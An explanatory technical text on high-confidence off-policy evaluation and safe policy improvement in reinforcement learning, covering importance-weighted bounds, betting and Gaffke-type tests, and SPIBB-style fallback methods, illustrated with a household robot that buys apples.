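- In Level-Based Foraging, two agents have to collect food together, and the constraint was a minimum expected return. With 10,000 episodes and the t test, the method returned a policy about 75% of the time, and it never returned an unsafe one. The method without a safety test also stopped choosing unsafe policies from about 5,000 episodes.

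The foraging constraint has the same form as the household's demand for at least two apples. When the constraint and the objective are the same quantity, more data also helps an ordinary maximizer satisfy the constraint. In Chain World and blackjack, where a higher return could mean less agreement, the maximizer kept choosing unsafe policies.

Zorzi and colleagues supplied the candidates themselves and chose each threshold by hand so that only some of them were safe. The certificates also depend on the assumption that the teammates act independently of the agent's choice of policy and follow the same policies after the data collection as before. A teammate that adapts to the new policy would violate this assumption, and no one could detect this in advance from the recorded episodes.

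## How can data from an old policy bound the return of a new one?

Testing a new shopping policy takes a real trip, and if the policy is bad, the household goes without apples. But the household has a record of trips under its old policy. Off-policy evaluation uses episodes from one policy, the behaviour policy, to estimate the expected return of another, the candidate policy, before anyone uses it. High-confidence off-policy evaluation adds a bound on that return that fails with probability at most δ, so it can serve as the safety test of a Seldonian algorithm.

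### Reweighting recorded episodes

The candidate would produce some of the recorded episodes more often than the behaviour policy did, and these should count for more. Write π_b for the behaviour policy, π_c for the candidate, and h for an episode with states s₁, s₂, … and actions a₁, a₂, …. A policy π produces h with probability

Pr(h|π) = Pr(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · T(s₃|s₂,a₂) · …

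where T is the true probability of each next state. The importance weight w(h) is the candidate's probability of producing h divided by the behaviour policy's. Both policies face the same environment, so everything cancels except the probabilities of the actions:

w(h) = [π_c(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] · [π_c(a₂|s₂) / π_b(a₂|s₂)] · …

The importance-weighted return is this weight times the episode's return G(h). Its average over the behaviour policy's episodes is

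Σ Pr(h|π_b) · w(h) · G(h) = Σ Pr(h|π_c) · G(h),

which is the candidate's expected return. The weighted return is therefore an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is correct on average.

Suppose the old policy walked or took the bus with probability 1/2 each, and bought one or two packs of three apples with probability 1/2 each. The candidate always takes the bus and then buys two packs with probability 1/4, which gives it an expected return of 2.5 apples. There are five kinds of recorded day:

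| Recorded day | Probability under the old policy | Apples | Weight | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, one pack | 1/4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk, two packs | 1/4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bus doesn't arrive | 1/6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bus, one pack | 1/6 | 3 | 2 · 1.5 = 3 | 9 |
| Bus, two packs | 1/6 | 6 | 2 · 0.5 = 1 | 6 |

The average weighted return is 9/6 + 6/6 = 2.5. The weights don't depend on how often the bus arrives. If it arrived on only half of the days, the last two rows would each have probability 1/8 and the average would be 1.875, which is the candidate's true expected return in that case.

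The household does need to know the probabilities with which the old policy chose its actions. Its description of the state can be incomplete, since the doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) proves the same result for policies that act on partial observations.

The estimate is unbiased only if the behaviour policy has a nonzero probability of taking any action the candidate might take in the same situation. This condition is called overlap. If the old policy had always bought a single pack, the records would contain no bus trips with six apples, and the average weighted return would be 1.5, one apple too low. When returns are never negative, missing episodes can only lower the average, so a valid lower bound on the average is still a valid lower bound for the candidate. A valid upper bound on the average, however, may be below the candidate's true expected return.

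### Why the estimates have a long tail

In the apple example, a weighted return can reach nine apples, although nobody brings home more than six. With more steps, the gap becomes much larger. Thomas illustrates this with a small grid world in which the behaviour policy picks one of four directions at random for up to 100 steps. The candidate policy is better, with an expected return of about 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 500,000 recorded episodes, the average weighted return was also 0.900, but about 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero and the largest was 68.3.

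Most random walks are very unlike the candidate's behavior, so their weights are tiny. The few that resemble it must represent all the episodes the candidate would have produced, so their weights are large. A small sample usually contains none of these few and gives an estimate that is too low, but occasionally it contains one and gives an estimate that is far too high.

The largest value observed was also far below the largest possible one. A candidate that is almost certain of its action at every step has a probability ratio of nearly 1/0.25 = 4 per step, so the product over 100 steps can approach 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Without knowing more about the environment, a user has to use this as the upper bound in Hoeffding's inequality.

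### Four lower bounds

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) compares four ways of turning weighted returns into a lower bound. The paper scales returns to lie between 0 and 1. Let X̄ be the average of n weighted returns, V their observed variance, and b the largest value a weighted return could take.

In Hoeffding's bound, which they call Chernoff-Hoeffding, the margin below X̄ is proportional to b/√n. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil published in 2009, is

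X̄ − √( 2V · ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7b · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Here the main margin depends on the observed variance. The range b appears only in the last term, divided by n − 1 instead of the square root of n, so its influence shrinks much faster as n grows.

Anderson's bound relies on a limit to how far the observed distribution can be from the true one, and does not use b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of values below any given level exceeds the observed share by at most ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ). In the worst case, the highest values in the sample, making up a share ε of it, should have been zero, so the bound is the sample average after replacing them with zero. It requires all the episodes to come from a single behaviour policy.

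The fourth bound, the paper's own Theorem 1, replaces every weighted return above a chosen cap c with c, then applies the empirical Bernstein bound to the capped values, with c in place of b. Capping cannot raise the expected value, so a high-confidence lower bound on the capped mean also holds for the true mean. Capping would invalidate an upper bound.

The cap must be low enough to avoid the problem of the large range without discarding too much of the return. The theorem also requires that the cap not depend on the data used to compute the bound, for the same reason that a Seldonian algorithm needs fresh data for its safety test. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside one twentieth of the episodes, use their average and variance to predict the bound for each possible cap, and choose the cap with the highest predicted bound. They then compute the actual bound from the remaining episodes.

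They tested the four bounds on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard task in which a weak engine has to get a car up a hill. Each of the 100,000 recorded episodes had 20 steps. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, while the largest possible value was over a billion. With δ = 0.05, the lower bounds were:

| Bound | Lower bound on the expected return |
|---|---|
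| Theorem 1, with capped values | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Chernoff-Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

Since no return is below zero, the last two bounds give the user no information. The empirical Bernstein bound is about 45 times closer to zero than Hoeffding's, as the formulas predict for this n, but its range term would still need around a hundred billion episodes to fall to 0.1. With the best cap, near 100, that term is already below 0.01.

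Anderson's result shows that 430 of the 100,000 episodes supplied about 70% of the estimate. For n = 100,000, ε is 0.43%, so the bound sets the 430 largest values to zero, which lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.055.

### Certifying an advertising policy

Thomas and colleagues also tried the method on a digital marketing problem, using a simulator that Adobe had trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website. The policy chose between two classes of advertisement on each of a user's 20 visits, and the return was the total number of clicks. Users clicked on about 0.38% of the advertisements, so most episodes had a return of zero. The behaviour policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per episode, and the candidate, which came from an in-house learning algorithm, averaged 0.086.

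With two million recorded episodes, the capped bound with δ = 0.05 was 0.077, barely high enough to certify that the candidate was better than the old policy. Three million more episodes raised the bound to 0.0803. Thomas and colleagues then deployed the candidate in the simulator and added a million of its own episodes, which supported keeping it. They print the new bound as 0.81, apparently a misprint for 0.081, since the true value is 0.086. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22, even with 20 million episodes.

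The real website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so it could collect two million episodes. Few other users of the method have that much data. If clicks are roughly independent, running the candidate policy itself for about 2,600 episodes would give a t-test bound above 0.0765 about half the time. Establishing that the candidate's return was above 0.0765 from the old policy's records, with an exact bound, took several hundred times as many episodes. The experiment also used a simulator that stayed the same throughout, so it doesn't show whether the certificate would still have held if visitors' behaviour had changed.

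### Why long episodes are harder

The weight is a product over steps, so small differences between the two policies compound. If the candidate is 1.2 times as likely as the behaviour policy to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. With a ratio of 2, it is about a million. In the mountain-car task, the largest ratio was about 3 per step. The insulin algorithm avoided this problem because each episode was a day with a single choice of settings, and the ratio was never more than about 4.

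These are the largest weights, and the typical loss can be much milder. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, describe it with the effective sample size, the number of episodes from the candidate itself that would be about as informative as the recorded ones. This is roughly n divided by the average squared weight. Suppose there are two actions at every step, the behaviour policy picks each with probability 0.5, and the candidate picks them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared ratio is then 1.04 per step:

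| Steps per episode | Average squared weight | Value of 100,000 recorded episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | About 46,000 |
| 100 | 51 | About 2,000 |
| 200 | 2,550 | About 40 |

If the candidate instead always picks one particular action, the ratio is 2 or 0. After 20 steps, about one recorded episode in a million has a weight of about a million, and the rest have a weight of zero. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, uses a similar case to show that the problem can lie in the method rather than the data. A uniformly random behaviour policy may try every action in every state often enough to reveal all that matters, yet the variance of importance weighting still grows exponentially with the length of the episode, which researchers call the curse of horizon.

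The problem may not show up in the data either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an attempt to estimate the variance of the weights from 100,000 simulated episodes. The estimate for 64 steps was lower than the estimate for 32, although the true variance can only grow with the number of steps. The episodes that account for most of the variance were too rare to appear in the sample.

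One remedy is to choose a candidate close to the behaviour policy, which keeps the ratios near 1. The others change the estimator or the bound.

### Estimators with less noise

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it. Per-decision importance sampling therefore weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step:

Σ w₁..ₜ · rₜ, where w₁..ₜ is the product of the first t ratios.

This is still unbiased. In Thomas's grid world, it narrowed the range of observed estimates from 0–68.3 to 0.8–1.6. But rewards there could be negative, so the smallest possible estimate was about −10⁵⁸, and the capped bound needs nonnegative values. Subtracting the lowest possible reward from every reward, then adding the total back at the end, fixes this, but the largest observed estimate was then 60.5. The method also gains nothing when the whole return arrives at the last step, as it does when the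 robot buys its apples.

Thomas used the shifted version, with capping, in a later marketing experiment, where 100,000 episodes were enough to certify an improvement. The old policy's click rate was 0.432%, and the lower bound on the candidate's was 0.447%. The first experiment required two million episodes, but it used different policies, so the two figures are not exactly comparable.

Another option is to divide the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This self-normalized estimate always lies between the smallest and largest returns observed, but it is biased. With a single episode, for example, the weight cancels, leaving an estimate of the old policy's return. Kuzborskij and colleagues use the self-normalized estimate to derive a lower bound on the new policy's return that is valid for any number of observations. Their bound applies to problems with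 one decision per episode and assumes that exactly one action in each situation earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0.

Doubly robust estimators bring in a model, but only to reduce noise. Let V̂(s) be the model's estimate of the candidate's expected return from state s, and Q̂(s,a) its estimate after action a. Working backwards from the end of an episode, the estimate is

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · [rₜ + Dₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ)],

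where ρₜ is the probability ratio at step t. It starts with the model's prediction and adds a weighted correction for the difference between the prediction and what happened.

Suppose the model assumes that the bus arrives every day, so it predicts 3.75 apples for the candidate. On recorded days when the robot walked, the ratio is 0, so the estimate is 3.75. The estimate is also 3.75 on days when the bus arrived, because the prediction was right. On days when the bus didn't arrive, it is 3.75 + 2 · (0 − 3.75) = −3.75. Such days make up a sixth of the record, so the average is 3.75 · (5/6 − 1/6) = 2.5, the correct value. The wrong model still reduces the variance, from 13.25 to about 7.8. A correct model would reduce it to 6.25.

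These estimates can be negative, which is a drawback for exact bounds because a lower bound then has to allow for extreme values in both directions. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, accept a small bias to reduce noise. Their estimator, MAGIC, blends a weighted doubly robust estimate with the model's prediction, and its mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods. MAGIC is designed for accuracy and does not provide a confidence bound.

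### Approximate intervals

The bootstrap gets an interval for such estimators by drawing a new sample of n episodes from the recorded ones, with replacement, and computing the estimate again. After about 2,000 repetitions, the spread of the results indicates how uncertain the original estimate is. This works with almost any estimator and tends to need much less data than an exact bound. But it assumes that the recorded sample is representative, and a sample isn't representative if it lacks the rare, heavily weighted episodes.

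Thomas compared these methods on simulated data with a long upper tail, using up to 2,000 observations, a million trials for each sample size and δ = 0.05. The bootstrap failed, meaning its lower bound was above the true average, slightly more than 5% of the time. The t test failed less often, and its failure rate approached 5% as the sample grew. Anderson's bound and the capped bound never failed. These exact bounds were therefore far more cautious than δ = 0.05 required, which is a drawback because it makes "no solution found" more frequent.

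*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) calls bootstrap bounds "semi-safe" for this reason. It combines them with learned models in two ways. The first simulates the candidate policy in a model fitted to each bootstrap sample, and the second uses the model only inside a weighted doubly robust estimate. Simulation can need very little data, but if no model of the chosen type can represent the real environment, the interval settles around a wrong value however many episodes the user collects. The interval's validity then depends on the model, much as an aspiration-based agent's exact guarantee does. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two more ways to build intervals from combined real and synthetic data.

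### Weighting states instead of episodes

Two episodes can take different routes to the same state, and in a Markov environment what happens next doesn't depend on the route. It is therefore enough to correct for how often each policy reaches a state and takes a given action there. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) defines the weight as

w(s,a) = d(s,a) / q(s,a),

where d is the candidate's share of visits to the state-action pair and q is its share in the recorded data. Overlap now means that q must be above zero wherever d is. The weights can still be large if the candidate often goes where the old policy rarely went, but they no longer multiply from step to step. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the error then grows only polynomially with the length of the episode. Without the Markov property, the best achievable error generally still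 grows exponentially.

However, d is unknown. The probability ratios of actions follow from the two policies, but how often the candidate would reach a state depends on the environment, so this has to be estimated too. Double reinforcement learning, a refinement, combines an estimated ratio with a learned value function. In the limit of unlimited data, it reaches the best possible precision if the product of their two errors shrinks fast enough, but this result does not bound the error after 1,000 trips. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to intervals that are valid for finite samples under regularity conditions. An aspiration-based agent's actions also depend on its current target as well as on the state, so the weights would have to cover combinations of the two.

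### Betting against a hypothesis

A different approach leaves the weighted returns as they are and improves the inequality. To test the claim that the candidate averages at most v apples, imagine a sceptic who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against it. After each weighted return X, the sceptic's wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ · (X − v),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing X. If the claim is true, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The lower bound is the smallest v that the sceptic has not refuted in this way.

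In the apple example, take v = 1 and λ = 0.2. A weighted return of 0 multiplies the wealth by 0.8, a 6 by 2, and a 9 by 2.6. With the probabilities in the first table, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 24 recorded days, which refutes the claim at δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality would need about 54 days, and the household would have to know that no weighted return can exceed 9. The sceptic only has to know that none is negative, since a small enough bet then can't lead to debt. The sceptic also doesn't have to choose a cap or set data aside for choosing one.

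*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) applies this idea to off-policy evaluation and adds a second bet based on the fact that the weights average 1. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) develops bounds of this kind that don't require knowing the largest weight. Both give confidence sequences, which hold at all sample sizes at once, so the household can check the bound after every trip and stop when it likes. In *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) prove that betting intervals are narrower than empirical Bernstein intervals in large samples, and close to the best possible width.

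Much of this off-policy work is on contextual bandits, where each episode has a single decision. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026), for example, combines confidence sequences with capped doubly robust estimates for bandits with rewards between 0 and 1. The basic bet also works with the weighted returns of whole episodes, but it doesn't make their weights any smaller.

### The sharpest exact bounds of 2025 and 2026

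*An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, July 2026) proves a conjecture that Norbert Gaffke made in 2005. The conjecture gives a lower bound that suits weighted returns unusually well. To compute it, we include a zero alongside the n weighted returns and divide a total share of 1 at random among these n + 1 values, with every division equally likely. The average of the values, weighted by these shares, is random, and the bound is the level it falls below with probability δ. With a single weighted return of 9 and δ = 0.05, the average is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 9, so the bound is 0.45.

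The procedure resembles a bootstrap, but its guarantee is exact for any n. The observations must be independent and non-negative, but they need no upper limit. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, prove that the procedure is at least as strong as a betting test with the best fixed bet, even if the sceptic chooses that bet in hindsight. For data with a known range, they also prove that the width of the two-sided interval approaches that of the usual normal approximation as the sample grows. In their simulations, this interval was the shortest of those compared. They also construct a valid interval that is sometimes slightly shorter, but the gain is small in typical applications. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides software in Python and R.

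The bound adds no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does require the episodes to be independent. They would not be if the household changed its old policy in response to earlier trips. A betting bound can allow for this dependence, provided that each weighted return has the right expected value given the past. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) also points out that if the observations have different expected values, the bound applies to the largest of them, not their average. This is harmless if some of several behaviour policies lack overlap, since that only lowers the expected values of their weighted returns. But if the bus service got worse during the recording, the certificate could reflect the best period.

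Other recent results replace the known range with a different assumption. Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means*, derive exact intervals for unbounded data that approach the width of the normal approximation and allow some dependence between observations. The user must supply a limit on either how heavy the tails are or a moment above the second, such as the average cubed distance from the mean. With 1,000 observations and a supplied limit of twice the true standard deviation, their intervals were about 23% narrower than the standard ones for such data.

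With importance weights, a user can calculate a limit of this kind from the two policies alone. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the average cubed weight after 20 steps is 1.12²⁰, or about 10. For a candidate that always picks the same action, it is 4²⁰, about a trillion, so the assumption helps little. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) needs only a limit on a moment between the first and the second, so it covers weighted rewards with infinite variance. It too assumes a single decision per episode.

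A sharper inequality can't make up for episodes that the old policy never produced. If the candidate deterministically picks one of two actions at each of 20 steps and the old policy chose uniformly at random, there is a 39% chance that none of a million recorded episodes has a weight above zero. In that case, Gaffke's bound is zero. If exactly one episode matches and has the maximum return of 1, the bound is still only about 0.05.

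## What do safe policy improvement methods do where data are thin?

Records of an old policy contain little evidence about actions that it rarely took. Safe policy improvement methods deal with this by keeping the old policy unless the evidence for a change is strong enough. They start from a trusted policy, usually the one that produced the records, and return a new policy π for which

Pr( μ(π) ≥ μ(trusted) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ,

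where μ is the true expected return and ζ is a loss that the user is prepared to accept. With ζ = 0, the new policy is no worse than the trusted one. Some methods replace the right-hand side of the inner inequality with a fixed floor.

The trusted policy itself meets this condition, so these methods always have a policy to return. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) bases its safety proof on this fact. Its method considers every model of the environment compatible with the data and looks for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the trusted one. The trusted policy's improvement over itself is zero in every model, so the largest worst-case improvement can't be negative. This search is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm for it is known, and later methods do something simpler.

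### Accepting or rejecting a whole policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns off-policy bounds into a learning algorithm that follows the Seldonian sequence, first searching for a policy and then testing its safety. The user chooses δ and a floor for the expected return, and the algorithm uses a fifth of the episodes for the search.

Among the policies it expects to pass, the search picks the one with the highest predicted return. If it expects none to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound. With few episodes, it tends to pick policies that only look good on the training data. To limit this, the algorithm can mix each policy with the initial one, π₀:

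α · π(a|s) + (1 − α) · π₀(a|s).

With α = 0.5, an action that π₀ takes with probability 0.4 keeps a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, searching on one part of the training data and scoring the result on another.

In the mountain-car task, Thomas and colleagues set the floor at the initial policy's estimated return, with δ = 0.05. With the exact capped bound, 50 episodes never led to a change of policy, but 900 were enough for an improvement. With mixing, 400 were enough. With 5,000 episodes, the algorithm found an optimal policy whether it used the capped bound, the t test or the bootstrap.

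An incremental version, Daedalus, keeps a list of the policies that have passed. It runs the most promising one for a batch of episodes, then searches and tests again. After 200 mountain-car episodes, its average return was between 0.7 and 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the two approximate bounds. A single search on 200 episodes from the initial policy reached about 0.6, because better policies produce more useful records. However, δ applies to each round, not to the whole run. The version in the experiments also reuses old test episodes, which had already influenced the choice of later candidates, so its guarantee is strictly valid only up to the first change of policy.

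Daedalus also improved the policy in a small gridworld and in an advertising task based on data from a Fortune 20 company. It approved no unsafe policy in either, and its error rate in mountain car was below 0.6%. The advertising results come from only ten trials, so the lack of errors there is weak evidence. The floor was also an estimate. If a household underestimates its old policy's return and uses that estimate as the floor, the new policy can be worse than the old one even when the certificate is correct.

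### Falling back one action at a time

Rejecting a whole policy can waste good evidence. A household may have plenty of records about buying apples and very few about the bus. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, therefore make the decision separately for each action in each state. Their method, SPIBB, has nothing to do with the statistical bootstrap. It works as follows:

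1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the records, and estimate a model of the environment from the observed frequencies.
2. If a pair occurs fewer than N times, give that action the same probability as the trusted policy does.
3. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value.
4. Recompute the values under the new policy and repeat step 3 until nothing changes.

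Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 3 with four actions. Here the values stand for apples:

| Action | Estimated value | Records | Trusted policy | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Too few | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | Enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | Enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 4 | Too few | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A maximizer would always choose D, though D's high estimate may come from one or two lucky days. SPIBB keeps D's probability unchanged and moves probability from B to C, which raises the estimated average from 2.6 to 3 apples. The relaxed variant can also lower the probability of a rarely recorded action, but not raise it. This variant has no safety proof, but it was better and safer than the original in most of the experiments.

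One of these experiments used a gridworld with 25 states, in which the trusted policy had an expected return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size. A maximizer that treated the estimated model as correct improved the average return, but fairly often learned a catastrophic policy, sometimes even from large datasets. The trusted policy took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice, and the maximizer relied on those few records. With N = 20, SPIBB was safe even in the worst 1% of runs and came close to the optimum on large datasets.

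The benefit of SPIBB depends on how good the trusted policy is. In randomly generated environments with 50 states, ordinary learning easily and safely improved on a poor trusted policy, while SPIBB was too cautious on small datasets. When the trusted policy was nearly optimal, only the SPIBB methods remained safe in the worst 1% of runs.

A deep-learning version also improved on the trusted policy in a simulated helicopter task, where a standard DQN did worse than that policy. The helicopter almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the algorithm counts similar states instead. The safety theorem doesn't cover these approximate counts.

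### How large the count has to be

For the original SPIBB, the theorem gives the possible loss as

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N) · ln( 2 · S · A · 2^S / δ ) ) − Δ,

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is the largest absolute value of the expected return, and Δ is the new policy's improvement according to the estimated model. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of a reward with every step of delay. The term 1/(1 − γ) acts as a planning horizon, which is 20 steps for γ = 0.95.

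For a fixed V, the first term grows only linearly with this horizon, whereas importance weighting can need exponentially more data for longer episodes. Raising N shrinks the first term in proportion to 1/√N but leaves more actions to the trusted policy. If no pair reaches N, SPIBB returns the trusted policy.

In the gridworld with N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 128, but no return there can exceed 1, so the theorem rules out nothing. The evidence for SPIBB's safety in that task comes entirely from experiments.

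In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) calculated how large N must be for a meaningful guarantee. Their test problem was steering a boat that earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall, with 25 positions and five actions. The trusted policy scored 29.5 and random steering 20.7. To guarantee a score at most 8 below the trusted policy's, which could still be barely better than random steering, N would have to be about 1.8 million. They left SPIBB out of that experiment because it would have returned the trusted policy unless the dataset contained far more than ten million observations.

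Much of this number comes from the factor 2^S, which allows for actions that can lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this factor by treating each transition as a series of yes-or-no questions: did the action lead to state 1, if not, to state 2, and so on. The logarithm then contains 8S²A²/δ, so the required count grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of roughly in proportion to it. This changes the proof but not the algorithm. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1, δ = 0.1 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the formulas give about 21 million records per pair instead of 100 million. A second refinement reduces the number further, but Wienhöft and colleagues still need over ten million, which they call infeasible.

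Knowledge about the environment can help more. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool records of events that have the same unknown probability. If a household knows that the buses on two routes are equally reliable, it can combine 100 trips on each route and estimate their reliability from all 200. The method also removes actions whose best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees. On some benchmarks, each of these techniques reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100.

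With pooling, one unlucky estimate can affect many actions at once. In some runs the new policy was worse than the old one, and by a larger margin than with standard SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues also set N by hand and then calculated the permitted loss. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, raising N from 200 to 1,000 reduced that loss from about 41 to 19, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Every observed loss stayed within the limits, but the limits were too wide for this to be a strong test.

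### A safety proof that did not hold

SPIBB's threshold is abrupt: with N = 20, an action with 19 records can't change at all, while one with 20 can change completely. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces it with a budget in each state:

Σ e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_trusted(a|s)| ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all actions and the uncertainty e(s,a) is proportional to one divided by the square root of the count. The new policy can change any action a little, and well-recorded actions a lot. Its authors claimed that this method was provably safe too.

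The proof assumed that uncertainty grows on average by less than a factor of 1/γ from one step to the next, where γ is the discount factor. Scholl and colleagues found a simple counterexample, in which an action leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the records contain the action 100 times, each final state has about 100/n records, so its uncertainty is about √n times as large as the action's. Two final states are enough to violate the assumption when γ is above 0.71. In random environments, they found no case with γ above 0.6 in which the assumption held throughout.

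Their repair also requires that, in every state, the new policy's actions look at least as good as the trusted policy's, judged by the average returns that followed those actions in the records. If the returns behind each average are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is at most εG/(1 − γ), where G is the largest absolute return. In the boat task, with a million recorded steps, the worst 1% of runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with a bound that uses the observed variance. The guaranteed minimum was 21.5. The repaired method was thus safe and useful, but it performed far better than its guarantee.

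### More than one requirement

A policy can improve one quantity by making another worse. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) requires the new policy to be no worse than the trusted one on every measured quantity, up to a permitted loss. The user's weights are used only to choose the best of the permitted policies. Adding quantities increases the error only slightly, because the error depends on their number only through the square root of a logarithm.

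In 100 random gridworlds with a goal and pits to avoid, this method stayed below the permitted failure rate of 10%, while a maximizer of the weighted sum often failed. Satija and colleagues also applied it to records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with the use of rare treatments as a second quantity to keep low. In 722 of 750 patient states, clinicians usually gave no vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A policy trained only for survival recommended them in 562 of these states, while a policy from Satija and colleagues' method, with equal weights, recommended them in 93. The evaluation relied on off-policy estimates, so it doesn't show how patients would have fared.

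The method combines the soft budget with a condition like the one Scholl and colleagues later added. However, it evaluates actions using the estimated model. Scholl and colleagues replaced such model-based estimates with averages of recorded returns because they didn't see how Hoeffding's inequality could apply to the estimates, so the method's proof may need the same correction.

Satija and colleagues also explain that this approach can certify a fixed floor only if the floor is no higher than the trusted policy's return plus the estimated improvement minus the error margin. If the trusted policy averages 1.9 apples, the estimated improvement is 0.5 and the margin is 0.3, the household can ask for at most 2.1. For anything higher, the algorithm should return "no solution found".

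All of these methods assume that the trusted policy is acceptable. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption by adding a shield, which blocks actions that are too dangerous. The user specifies which states are unsafe, which states the agent should reach, and which transitions are possible. The algorithm uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate an interval for each transition probability. For each action, it then calculates the best chance of reaching a target state without passing through an unsafe one, assuming the least favourable values in these intervals. The shield blocks actions for which this chance is too low, and SPIBB chooses among the rest.

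Actions with few records have wide intervals, so the shield will tend to block them even if the trusted policy takes them. In most experiments across four benchmarks, shielding prevented unsafe policies and improved average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. But the shield accounts only for the risk from the current state onwards, not the risks an agent has already taken, so it doesn't directly limit the probability of disaster over a whole episode.

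### Falling back with a target

A guarantee of "no worse than before" only rules out a lower average, but a policy can also miss a target by averaging too much. The household's old policy, which chose at random between walking and the bus and between one pack and two, averages 3.75 apples. With a target of 2.5, that is 50% too many. Every improvement method would count a policy that averages exactly 2.5 as a loss of 1.25 apples, and would look for one closer to six. If the old policy averaged less than the target, improvement would bring the robot closer to it at first but could then overshoot.

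Scoring each day by its distance from the target doesn't ensure the right average either. With the method of Satija and colleagues, the household could list the number of apples and its negative as two separate quantities. The average number of apples could then rise or fall by no more than the permitted loss. This is useful if the old policy is already on target and the household wants to save money, but it keeps the new average close to the old one even when the old one is off target.

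Falling back on the old policy partway through an episode can also make an aspiration-based agent miss its target. Suppose the robot takes the bus with a target of 2.5 apples, which requires an average of 3.75 whenever it reaches the market. If it has too few records of the market and copies the old policy there, it averages 4.5 at the market and 3 overall. SPIBB can copy the old policy locally because it only has to avoid a loss, but an aspiration-based agent has to compensate elsewhere. The robot could stay in on one day in six, which would lower its average to 5/6 of 3, or 2.5, but to work this out it must know how often the bus arrives.

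When an algorithm returns "no solution found", the household can keep the old policy. It can estimate that policy's average number of apples directly, because the records come from the same policy and need no importance weights. After 1,000 trips, Hoeffding's inequality gives this average to within about 0.26 apples in either direction, with δ = 0.05. The household then knows roughly what surplus to expect, but the surplus continues for as long as it keeps the policy.

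Doing nothing brings home zero apples, which misses the target by twice as much as the old policy does. It can also do harm, as the insulin example shows. But because its return is certain, it can be useful as part of a mixture. If the robot follows the old policy with probability 2/3 and otherwise stays in, it averages the target of 2.5 apples, and nobody needs to know the bus timetable. The returns vary more, however, and the robot brings home nothing on four days in nine, compared with one in six under the old policy. The mixture works only when the old policy overshoots the target.

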